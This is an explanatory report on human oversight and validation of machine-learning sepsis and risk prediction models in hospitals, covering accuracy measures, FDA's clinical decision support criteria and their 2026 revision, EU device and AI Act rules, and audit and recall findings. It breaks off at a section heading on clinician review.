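# Human oversight and independent validation of machine-learning models in clinical decision support

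## How a predictive model reaches a clinician, and how its accuracy is measured

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations for a decision about care. Much of it applies fixed rules, such as warning a doctor who prescribes a drug the patient is allergic to. A predictive model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates one patient's probability of a diagnosis or future event, such as developing sepsis (a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail) on a ward or returning to hospital within a month of going home. In machine learning, a computer procedure fits the model's formula to the records of past patients, instead of a person writing it by hand.

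In a 2024 survey of US acute care hospitals, 71% reported using predictive models inside their electronic health record, up from 66% a year earlier (ASTP, 2025). The American Hospital Association ran the survey with funding from the federal office for health information technology, then named ASTP. Use was more common in hospitals that belong to a larger system (86%) than in independent ones (37%). Of the hospitals with models, four in five used some from the company that sells them their record system, and half used some they had developed themselves.

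A model can miss a sick patient, which delays treatment, or flag a well one, which takes up a nurse's time and may lead to unnecessary antibiotics. Regulators, hospitals and researchers have placed checks at several points between the data and the patient's care, and the errors each check can catch depend on its position in that process.

### From past records to a clinician's action

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes most of the steps by which one model, COMPOSER, reached clinicians. The University of California San Diego built the model and runs it in two emergency departments. To develop it, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues assembled past records of 515,720 patients from two US health systems into six cohorts, as described in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I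 don’t know”* (2021).

Each past patient must be labeled as having had sepsis or not, but no single laboratory test can determine this. The San Diego team counted a patient as septic when staff had drawn a blood culture and given at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, and a standard score of organ failure had risen by two points or more around the same time. The label depends partly on what clinicians did, so a patient whose infection nobody suspected is labeled as not having sepsis. Data governance rules, which cover what records a developer may use and how good they must be, apply at this step.

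Training then adjusts the model's numerical weights until its scores separate, as well as possible, the past patients who developed sepsis from those who did not. COMPOSER uses laboratory results, vital signs, age, sex, other illnesses and current drugs to score the risk that sepsis will begin within four hours. When a patient's data differ too much from the training records, it outputs "indeterminate".

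External validation means testing the finished model, with its weights fixed, on patients from a different place or time than those used to develop it. The validation is also independent if the testers neither built the model nor sell it. If the law treats the software as a medical device, regulators also review it at this stage, before it goes on sale.

For a score to prompt action, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the model raises an alert. The San Diego team set COMPOSER's threshold to identify 80% of patients with sepsis. Earlier work had shown that about one in five alerts would be correct at that setting.

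Before any nurse saw an alert, the hospital ran the model in silent mode. Physicians reviewed its output for current patients, and the team adjusted the algorithm in response. Local validation and silent evaluation take place at this stage, the last one at which the model's errors cannot harm patients.

In live use, the record system sends new data to the model every hour, and the chart then shows the score and the inputs that contributed most to it. If the score is above the threshold, an alert appears when a nurse opens the chart. The team chose nurses because they open charts often, while an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at once. The nurse can answer that there is no sign of infection, that treatment is already under way, or that a doctor will be notified immediately. Any of these answers silences the alert for 8 or 12 hours.

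This is the step where clinicians exercise oversight, meaning a health professional's ability and duty to understand, question, override or stop a model's output. Nurses at San Diego together received about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. They passed on more than half to a doctor and closed about 6% without an answer. Patients whose nurse called the doctor got antibiotics sooner, but nurses presumably call about the patients who look sickest, so the difference is a poor measure of the alert's own effect.

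After launch, the hospital monitors the model for drift, a change in patients, data or care that alters the model's performance. The hospital tracks the typical value of every input, rechecks the model's accuracy biweekly, and has a plan to retrain the model if accuracy falls below a set limit.

In the five months after launch, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% expected from the earlier trend. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison without a control group, and the decrease was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals. Boussina and colleagues also did not study how the alerts affected patients who turned out not to have sepsis. These patients accounted for most of the alerts, since only one alert in five was correct.

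### Who can see what

The San Diego hospital developed its own model, so the people responsible for its patients could also inspect the model. Most hospitals are not in that position. The developer (a record-system vendor, another company or the hospital itself) holds the training data, the weights and the test results. A hospital that buys a model, such as the widely used sepsis model from the record vendor Epic Systems, has only the model's scores, the outcomes of its own patients and whatever the vendor discloses.

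Since January 2025, US rules have required vendors of certified health record software to show users 31 "source attributes" of any predictive tool they offer, including who built and paid for it, what data it came from, how the developer validated it and how well it performs. A rule known as HTI-5 will end this requirement on 28 December 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives the fullest account of the change. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) also reports the end of these "model card" disclosures.

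The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which recently returned to that name, wrote the rule and also funded the hospital survey. It argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care. This is probably true but only partly relevant, because the main readers were the hospital committees that choose and check models, as several public comments pointed out. From the end of December, a committee that wants the same facts will have to require them in the purchase contract.

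The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and reviews what developers submit to it. By the end of 2025 it had authorized more than 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). But many of the prediction tools inside record systems fall outside device review, as Nonalgorithmic points out.

The clinician usually sees an alert, sometimes with reasons, but does not directly see the patients for whom the model raised no alert. Patients see the least. In the San Diego study, for example, the alert went to staff, and the ethics board waived informed consent.

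### Laws, guidance, standards and recommendations

The checks occur at different points along this path, and only some are legally binding. Regulators and courts can enforce binding law, and the main example in both the United States and the European Union is the law on medical devices. A regulator's guidance explains how the agency interprets the law or what it thinks wise, and a developer may depart from it and still comply with the law. ONC's advice to hospitals is nonbinding guidance. *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, from AHIMA, an association of health-records professionals, notes that ONC "recommends" judging models by whether they are fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

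ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the HTI-5 rule, describes the certification programme for record software as voluntary, but a developer that wants the certificate must meet every condition attached to it. More than 96% of US hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), so adding or removing a condition affects nearly every hospital in the country.

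Professional standards come from the organizations that clinicians and hospitals belong to. They are not law, but a licensing board or court may judge someone's conduct against them. Associations also give non-binding advice, which carries less weight. For example, the American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) urges hospitals to set up multidisciplinary oversight early.

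Research recommendations have even less force outside academia. Under the TRIPOD reporting guideline, which *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* extends, every paper on a prediction model should report at least the model's discrimination and calibration. Journals can require this, but a vendor that publishes nothing can ignore it.

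### What the accuracy figures mean

Once a threshold is set, every patient falls into one of four groups: correct alert, false alert, missed case, or correct absence of an alert. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports these counts for ADNEX, a model that estimates, before surgery, the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10%, the model classified 414 of them as high-risk and missed 20. It also classified 164 of the 460 women with benign tumours as high-risk, and correctly left out the other 296.

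Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, here 414 of 578, or 72%. Sensitivity and specificity are calculated among people whose outcome is already known, but nobody knows the outcome yet when an alert appears. A nurse seeing the alert needs to know how likely it is to be correct, which PPV measures.

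Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. Van Calster and colleagues want the threshold to be chosen according to its medical consequences. A 10% threshold for ADNEX means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one, and clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. They object to fixing a minimum sensitivity in advance, because the threshold that achieves it may imply different trade-offs in different places. COMPOSER's 80% sensitivity target is an example, though it is perhaps easier to defend because a false alert first takes up a nurse's attention rather than leading directly to an operation.

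AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called the C-statistic) is the usual measure of discrimination, the ability to rank patients by risk. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Calculating it doesn't require choosing a threshold. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. ADNEX scored 0.91, and COMPOSER scored about 0.94 in emergency departments.

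Researchers disagree about how much AUROC, also called the C-statistic, is worth. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* objects to it because these scores are mostly used where the condition is rare. Van Calster and colleagues reply to arguments of this type that AUROC is not misleading, because it measures ranking, which is all it should measure. Both sides agree that a high AUROC does not show that a model is useful. A hospital that receives only an AUROC from a vendor cannot work out how many false alerts to expect.

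Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which events occur. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the event. AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, the AUROC would stay the same, but a woman who almost certainly has cancer would have a predicted risk below 1%. Some scores are not probabilities, and a nurse who reads a score of 25 as a 25% risk may be badly wrong.

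### The same model in two hospitals

Suppose a sepsis model has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and two hospitals each run it on 10,000 admissions. Sepsis develops in 5% of patients at the first hospital and 1% at the second.

| | 5% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 500 | 100 |
| True alerts | 400 | 80 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 20 |
| Patients without sepsis | 9,500 | 9,900 |
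| False alerts | 950 | 990 |
| PPV | about 30% | about 7% |

Staff at the second hospital answer almost as many alerts as staff at the first (1,070 against 1,350) but find only a fifth as many patients with the condition. Overall accuracy does not show this difference, because the model classifies about 90% of patients correctly at both hospitals. At the second hospital, a program that never raised an alert would classify 99% correctly.

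The general relation is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

When a condition is rare, false positives make up a larger share of all positive results. Even with sensitivity and specificity both at 99%, a prevalence of 2% gives a positive predictive value (PPV) of only 67%.

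Sepsis prevalence varies more between real hospitals than between the two in the table. In *Artificial intelligence in sepsis early prediction and diagnosis using unstructured data*, Goh and colleagues (2021) cite a study of 409 US hospitals where it ranged from 1.8% to 12%. They estimated that their own model's PPV would be about 8% at the lowest prevalence and 40% at the highest. They add that most developers train on data with extra sepsis cases mixed in, up to half of all patients, and a PPV calculated from such data will be too high. In *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification*, a third of the study sample had sepsis and the PPV was 87%, but it fell to 35% when recalculated for an emergency department with 5% prevalence.

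The table holds sensitivity and specificity constant, but in practice both vary with the patients. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the current Epic model in three hospitals near Boston. Sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34, yet PPV was lower in the older group (14% versus 23%) because specificity fell from 99% in the younger group to 68% in the older. Older patients probably score higher whether or not they have sepsis, so a single threshold flags far more of them. A hospital therefore has to measure its PPV by counting alerts and outcomes among its own patients, rather than by putting its prevalence and the vendor's sensitivity and specificity into the formula.

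Whether a PPV is high enough depends on what happens after an alert. If clinicians would accept nine false alerts for each true one, the ratio behind ADNEX's 10% threshold, then the model is useful at the first hospital, which has 2.4 false alerts per true one. At the second, which has more than 12, it is a burden unless the hospital can raise the threshold and accept the extra missed cases.

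## Which models regulators review, and what evidence they ask for

Before a hospital buys a model, it wants to know how many of the model's alerts will be correct, and a regulator can require the developer to measure this. In the United States, the FDA can require this only for medical devices. In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a device, as the FDA explains.

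### The US test for a device

The exclusion in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has four criteria, and software that fails any of them remains a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The guidance is nonbinding, but it shows developers which products the agency intends to regulate.

Under Criterion 1, the software must not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or "a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system", such as the leads of a heart monitor. The FDA takes "pattern" to mean multiple, sequential or repeated measurements, which includes the waveform of an electrocardiogram but not a blood pressure reading at a clinic visit.

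Under Criterion 2, the software may instead use medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as clinical guidelines and published studies. FDA generally takes patient information to mean information that clinicians could exchange in conversation, and whose relevance to the patient's care rests on well-understood and accepted sources. Examples include age, symptoms, diagnoses, discharge summaries and individual test results. A radiologist's written report therefore qualifies, but the scan itself does not.

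Criterion 3 requires the software to support health professionals or give them recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition. FDA accepts a list of options, ranked or unranked, but not "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". Software that advises patients or their families fails this criterion, even if the advice is harmless.

Criterion 4 requires that the professional be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation. FDA holds that professionals do not have time for such a review when a decision is urgent.

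The guidance gives paired examples in which a small change moves a product across the line.

| FDA does not regulate | FDA regulates | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Next-step options based on laboratory glucose results | Alerts to a clinician based on a continuous glucose monitor | Separate results or a pattern |
| A summary of a radiologist's findings | The same summary, with software measuring the image itself | Information or an image |
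| Risk of future cardiovascular events | Risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Time to act |
| Risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Risk of death in hospital, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation | Time to act, and the input |
| Choice of care for chronic low back pain | Choice of care for back pain after an injury | Urgency |

The left-hand column includes products in two legal positions. The software that reads laboratory glucose results is not a device, provided that it also meets criterion 4. The cardiovascular score gives a single specific output, so it fails criterion 3 and is a device, but FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules against it, a practice called enforcement discretion. Developers can sell either product, but FDA can end this discretion for the score without a change in the law.

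For hospital models, the hardest boundary to draw is between separate measurements and a pattern. FDA says that routine vital signs taken at separate encounters generally do not form a pattern by themselves. But it classes hourly pulse and oxygen readings as a pattern, in an example of software that analyzes them from the health record to detect a deteriorating patient. FDA acknowledges a continuum between a single sample and continuous sampling. Most models that monitor ward patients analyze vital signs many times a day, so they are probably regulated, even though every number they use was already in the chart.

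### What changed in January 2026

FDA issued the new guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing a stricter version from 2022. On 29 January it replaced the new guidance with a corrected version, which only deleted a reference to time-critical decisions from two pages to match the rest of the document.

The main change from FDA's 2022 guidance concerns software that gives a single recommendation, which the 2022 version treated as a device. The law firm Covington points out that this seemed to require developers to list extra options even when only one was medically sensible. FDA now exercises enforcement discretion, meaning it does not intend to enforce device requirements, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This would cover, for example, a tool that recommends one particular approved antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous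 antibiotic use.

FDA also dropped a sentence from the 2022 guidance that had made almost every predictive model a device. It stated that a risk probability or risk score for a specific condition was a specific output. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the new text does not say that risk scores can satisfy criterion 3, but instead lists several among the products FDA will leave alone. They also find that FDA expects less detailed disclosure under criterion 4 than before, which suits developers who want to protect proprietary methods.

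FDA left other parts of its policy in place. Software that reads images or continuous signals is still a device, and so is software for patients. Commentators disagree about whether the revision changed how FDA treats software for urgent decisions. Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device rules, describes the revision as an attempt to largely remove time-critical decision-making as a trigger for regulation. According to Covington, FDA moved the limit from its discussion of criterion 3 to criterion 4, with the same result for developers. The revised text supports Covington's reading, because FDA states there that software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" does not meet criterion 4.

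The guidance does not say how soon an event must be for its prediction to count as time-critical. In FDA's examples, a prediction of an event within 24 hours is time-critical and one within 90 days is not. A model that predicts readmission within 30 days of discharge falls between them. FDA treats software that predicts hospitalization for heart failure from daily heart rate and oxygen readings as a device, partly because it supports time-critical decisions, which points towards regulating readmission models too. A readmission model that runs once, at discharge, on diagnoses and past admissions has a better case for avoiding regulation. The guidance gives its developer no clear rule for judging this, and does not define when a single option is "clinically appropriate".

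Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", and FDA issued it without first asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise device companies and think FDA was long too conservative about low-risk software, still doubt whether it has put patient safety first. They write that risk scores may harm patients if nobody has properly validated them. Goodman and Morgan (2026) conclude in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* that researchers will have to keep pace with what hospitals deploy. Checking a long-range risk score before use now falls mostly to the hospital.

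The opposite complaint is that the line for device status is still in the wrong place. Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* argue that developers remove time-sensitive alerts from their products to avoid device status, and that hospitals hesitate to adopt tools when an ordinary workflow feature might trigger it. Bipartisan Policy Center's *BPC Response HHS Health Sector AI RFI* (2026) likewise reports that companies design some tools to stay outside FDA's jurisdiction. If so, the test affects how products are designed as well as how they are classified, and developers may be removing features that would have helped nurses reach patients in time.

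### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis alerts show how far practice has drifted from FDA guidance. FDA counts software as a device if it analyzes a patient's medical information to detect a life-threatening condition, "such as stroke or sepsis", and alerts a health professional, even if its inputs are ordinary. Such software fails criterion 3 because it gives a specific diagnostic output or directive, and criterion 4 because the decision is urgent. If a developer removed the alarm and displayed only a score, a prediction that sepsis will begin within a few hours would still call for a quick decision.

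Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore was the first product to go through review as sepsis prediction software. The FDA authorized it on 2 April 2024 and created a new device category for it, "software device to aid in the prediction or diagnosis of sepsis" (FDA, 2024). On 30 April 2026, the FDA cleared a second product in that category, the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device (FDA, 2026). Bayesian Health describes it as the first AI-based device with FDA clearance that detects sepsis before a clinician suspects it, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*.

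Most patients whom software screens for sepsis probably encounter a product other than the first one FDA authorized. Epic had put its sepsis model into 170 hospitals and care providers by the time Pew Charitable Trusts published *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, which notes that the model did not have to undergo FDA review first. Hundreds of US hospitals now have the model's second version, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. When the first authorized product arrived, hospitals were already using early-detection tools that FDA had not reviewed, MedTech Dive reports.

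FDA's guidance does not exempt a sepsis alert just because it comes with the record system. These models run without authorization for practical reasons. Epic introduced its model in 2017, five years before FDA settled its reading of the four criteria, and PAIR Center's *A bold first toe into the uncharted waters* describes the fate of models released before the criteria as uncertain. A vendor can also argue that FDA's reading goes beyond the statute, which does not mention urgency. According to Reason Foundation, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb and Senator Bill Cassidy made a similar objection in a letter to the agency in April 2024.

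Enforcement matters more than either argument. Corso, Kim and colleagues write in *Bridging the gap* that health systems know some of their decision support falls within FDA's oversight, and that ambiguous rules and "low-intensity enforcement" keep it in use. They propose letting the public see which decision support software is in use, and a structured dialogue about it between FDA and industry. This would at least let a hospital learn which of its tools FDA has reviewed. Companies that comply would still be at a disadvantage, because they pay for testing and review and then compete with a model that is already in the hospital's record system.

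### Models that hospitals build

Many hospitals also use models they built themselves. FDA's sepsis example describes what the software does and makes no exception for software that a hospital wrote for its own use, but The Regulatory Review notes that in practice these models often stay outside FDA review. PAIR Center, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, states that no federal regulatory standards exist for predictive decision support that hospitals develop locally.

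In a 2026 opinion article in *JAMA Health Forum*, Gottlieb argues that Congress should create a specific framework for models that academic medical centers both develop and use. The framework would regulate these models, but not as commercial devices. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, interviewed three experts for its report *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, and all three supported the plan.

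The case for sparing hospital-built models full device review is fairly strong. A university hospital such as the one in San Diego can inspect its own model, so it can find and correct an error faster than a company several states away. The documentation and quality system required for full device review might lead such a hospital to stop building models and buy one instead.

A rule that depends on who built the model also has difficulties. A wrong sepsis score delays antibiotics by the same amount whoever wrote the code. UC San Diego, itself a developer of the kind Gottlieb would treat separately, asks in its *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* for one regulatory approach regardless of whether a record vendor, another company or a researcher built the tool. Gottlieb's proposal is also for academic medical centers, but community hospitals build models too and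 tend to have fewer people to check them. Successful models rarely stay where they were built, and the argument from local knowledge no longer applies once a second hospital adopts one.

Penn LDI, a health policy institute, has published a rival proposal for Congress to license clinical AI and set up an Office of Clinical AI Oversight. Its proponents could accept federal law overriding state rules, but only if a real federal standard replaced them.

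In *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, Gottlieb (2025) argued against classifying tools inside the medical record as devices, and asked FDA to return to an older reading of the Cures Act that exempted more of them. Healthcare Dive reported that he was then a partner in a venture capital firm and sat on the boards of Illumina and Tempus AI, which have a commercial interest in these rules. In his 2026 plan, he concedes that hospital-built models, most of which are now unregulated, need some regulation.

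### The European Union and the United Kingdom

European law covers more models. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, defines a device by its medical purpose, which can include "prediction" and "prognosis". It does not exclude software on the grounds that a clinician can review its reasoning. A model that estimates an individual patient's risk of sepsis or readmission to guide care is therefore normally a device, and the main legal question is which class it belongs to.

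Rule 11 of the Regulation assigns the class according to the harm that a wrong decision could cause. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Read literally, the rule would put a sepsis alert in class III. EU guidance also considers how strongly the output influences the decision, so a developer can argue for a lower class.

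A product's class determines who checks it. A manufacturer can certify most class I software itself, but from class IIa upwards it needs a notified body, a private organization that a member state authorizes to assess devices. Under the previous directive, manufacturers could place much decision support software in class I. Products that were lawfully on the market under the old rules and met certain later deadlines have until the end of 2028 to comply with the new rules.

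Unlike US law, the Regulation has an explicit rule for software that a hospital makes for its own patients. Article 5(5) exempts such software from most requirements if the hospital runs a quality management system, publishes a declaration about the device and does not transfer it to another legal entity. The hospital must also justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs, which gets harder as more companies certify sepsis models.

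The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties. An AI system is "high-risk" under Article 6(1) if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device rules require a third party to assess it. This covers almost all predictive models in class IIa or above. Their developers must manage risks, keep technical records and logs, test accuracy and robustness, and meet requirements on training data and human oversight.

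Those duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 August 2028. Until then, the Medical Device Regulation remains the main check on a model before sale.

The delay has not settled whether medical AI should be subject to both laws. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act's annex, where most of the high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. Manufacturers favor this, arguing that device law already requires risk management, testing and surveillance after sale, and that there are too few notified bodies to handle a second set of requirements. Opponents reply that device law was written for products in general and has few provisions on biased training data or on how a person can override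 an automated system.

The AI Act already lets a notified body assess both sets of requirements together and lets a company keep one set of documents, so the "double regulation" manufacturers complain about need not mean two certificates. However, the Act's demands on data and oversight are largely additional.

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 still follow the older European directives, so a manufacturer can place some decision support in class I and certify it without outside review. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency has said it intends to move much of this software into higher classes. Northern Ireland applies the EU's Medical Device Regulation.

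### What a developer must show before marketing

FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk and has a route to market for each level. A developer of a high-risk, class III device applies for premarket approval and must show directly that the device is safe and effective. For a new type of device with low or moderate risk, the developer can make a De Novo request, as Prenosis did. FDA then decides what evidence the whole category needs. Later products of the same type use the 510(k) route and must show that they are "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. Most AI-enabled devices take the 510(k) route, often without a clinical trial, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center.

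FDA's 2024 order on sepsis software describes the required evidence in unusual detail. The order places the software in class II and sets "special controls" that developers must meet. They must test the model on patients representative of its intended population, using data of the quality a hospital is likely to have. They must explain how they determined which patients had sepsis and justify that method clinically. They must also report measures such as sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value, with separate results for each study site and relevant demographic group.

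FDA also wants tests of what happens when inputs are missing or slightly wrong. A study of users must show that clinicians can interpret the output correctly. The label has to summarize the data and results, describe when the model may perform poorly, and warn against relying on the output alone. The developer also needs a plan to track performance after launch and tell users about it.

This is much more than a hospital normally receives with an unreviewed model. The controls require the test data to be distinct from the training data, but they do not require the data to come from different hospitals or anyone other than the developer to run the test. They also concern the accuracy of the score, and a developer need not show that patients do better when clinicians see the score.

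Prenosis collected data prospectively, enrolling patients as they came in instead of searching old records. *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* reports that five US institutions enrolled adults with suspected infection between April 2017 and July 2022. *From sepsis biomarker discovery to regulated in vitro diagnostics* reports that Prenosis's score uses procalcitonin, C-reactive protein and lactate, which are blood markers of infection and poor circulation.

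Bayesian Health then named ImmunoScore as its predicate. FDA's published comparison shows how different two substantially equivalent products can be.

| | Sepsis ImmunoScore | Bayesian Health device |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults with suspected sepsis and a blood culture order | Any adult in the emergency department or hospital |
| Inputs | Up to 22 | 115 |
| Timing | One prediction | Continuous, within an hour of new data |
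| Output | Risk score and one of four categories | A "Sepsis Risk High" flag |
| Settings or patients without validation | Intensive care, labor and delivery, among others | Children, maternity units, surgery in the past 90 minutes, unstabilized trauma |

The difference in patients matters most. Suppose both products had 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. If 30% of patients with suspected sepsis had it, 77% of the alerts among them would be correct. Among all adult patients, with a prevalence of 5%, only 30% of alerts would be correct. Evidence for the predicate is therefore a poor guide to how many false alerts the newer device will produce. The special controls compensate by requiring each developer to test its own product on its own intended patients. In categories without such controls, regulators have to rely more on the comparison with a predicate.

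*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, draft guidance that FDA issued for comment in January 2025, covers AI-enabled devices in general. It recommends that a submission describe the model, the origin of its data, its performance in subgroups and the plan for monitoring it after sale. A developer in the sepsis category already has to provide most of this under the binding order.

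In the EU, the developer of a class IIa or higher model submits technical documentation to a notified body, which also audits the developer's quality system. The developer must supply a clinical evaluation, which EU guidance for software divides into three questions: whether the output has an established link to the condition, whether the software computes the output correctly, and whether it gives clinically useful results in the intended patients. Existing data can answer these questions for many products, but class III devices generally need a clinical investigation. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate and the developer can apply the CE mark.

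A hospital can read FDA's summary of a product it is considering, as with the two sepsis devices. The EU requires a public summary of clinical performance only for class III and implantable devices, so buyers of a class IIa or IIb model depend on what the manufacturer shares. This difference is one reason most audits of the evidence behind AI devices are American.

### What audits and recalls have found

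Authorization means that a developer met the requirements of its regulatory route, which vary widely. In *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) searched for published clinical validation of 521 AI devices on the FDA's list. They found none for 226, or 43%. Of the others, 144 had retrospective tests on existing records and 148 had prospective ones. Only 22 had been tested in a randomized trial, in which chance decides which patients or clinicians get the device.

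The Regulatory Review reports an even lower share for the larger list at the end of 2025, when randomized trials supported fewer than 2% of devices. Some of the missing evidence may be in confidential submissions, so these counts are a better measure of what a hospital can check than of what FDA saw. Most of the devices interpret medical images. A retrospective test on stored images can be quite informative for software that measures a structure on a scan. Retrospective testing is weaker evidence for a sepsis alert, because the alert's value depends on whether a nurse responds and whether treatment starts sooner.

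*Analysis of Devices Authorized by the FDA for Clinical Decision Support* covers decision support devices for critical care, a group closer to hospital prediction. It notes that the FDA's interpretation would bring most of these tools under regulation because the decisions they support are urgent. It also reports growing concern about the clinical evidence for them.

Recalls give a rough idea of the faults that regulators miss. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices that FDA had authorized by November 2024 with the agency's recall records and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, about 6% of the total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, and errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. Recalls were more frequent among devices without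 reported clinical validation. The study was observational, so other differences between the devices may explain part of that association. Still, the early timing suggests that more testing before sale would have caught some of the faults.

A recall here may mean a software correction rather than a withdrawal. It also requires that someone notice the fault and that FDA has authorized the product, so these figures exclude the sepsis models that hospitals run without authorization. Pew Charitable Trusts points out that no formal system monitored the Epic model's safety across hospitals, and that nobody was required to report to a central body when an error caused a patient to miss appropriate care.

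## What the rules require of clinician oversight

When a regulator has not reviewed a model, or has reviewed only its accuracy, a clinician is the last person who can stop an error from reaching the patient. Lawmakers and professional bodies all want a clinician in this role, but they differ on what it requires. US device law treats a clinician's ability to review a recommendation as a reason to leave software unregulated, whereas EU law makes oversight an extra duty for software that is already regulated. Medical associations mostly address doctors and insist that the doctor makes the final decision.

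### Criterion 4 and independent review

Under criterion 4 of the US device test, the developer must intend the software to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not "rely primarily" on them when diagnosing or treating a patient. Because the test concerns what the developer intends and makes possible, a product can pass even if no doctor reads the material that comes with it.

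FDA (2026) recommends that developers supply four kinds of information, on screen or in the labeling. They should state the software's purpose, who should use it and for which patients. They should list the inputs and explain plainly why each one matters, how staff should obtain it and how good the data must be. They should describe the algorithm's general method, the patients whose data they used to build and test it, and the results of clinical studies. This should let a doctor tell whether those patients resemble the doctor's own, whether the developer tested the model on separate data, and for which groups its performance is unknown or uneven. The output should also give the relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

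FDA wants this information in plain language, however complex or proprietary the software is, with the most useful details first so that readers are not overloaded. Developers may meet the criterion in other ways. FDA notes that some developers will need to test their designs with users.

The agency gives an example of a product that passes and one that fails. The first lists treatment options for patients with kidney failure. It passes because it names the practice guideline it follows, shows how the patient's data match the guideline's criteria, and reports missing inputs. The second suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm that its developer trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. Its use is not urgent and its labeling states its purpose, users and patients, but it fails because the doctor cannot tell which information it takes from the record, whether the developer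 kept the validation data separate, or which variables led to the recommendation.

The mammogram product would presumably pass if its developer disclosed this information, but the doctor's review would differ from a review of the kidney product. A doctor can read the kidney product's guideline and repeat the reasoning, which nobody can do with a model fitted to 100,000 cases. With the mammogram product, the doctor can only see which inputs counted most and decide whether the published test results inspire confidence.

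Software for urgent decisions fails criterion 4 even with good labeling, because clinicians lack the time to review it. FDA connects this with automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion. A clinician may follow wrong advice, or may fail to act because the software gave no prompt. FDA holds that urgency makes the bias worse because the user cannot properly consider other information. A sepsis alert therefore cannot meet the criterion, even if it shows the nurse every input and links to every validation study.

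### Review by a clinician in place of review by a regulator

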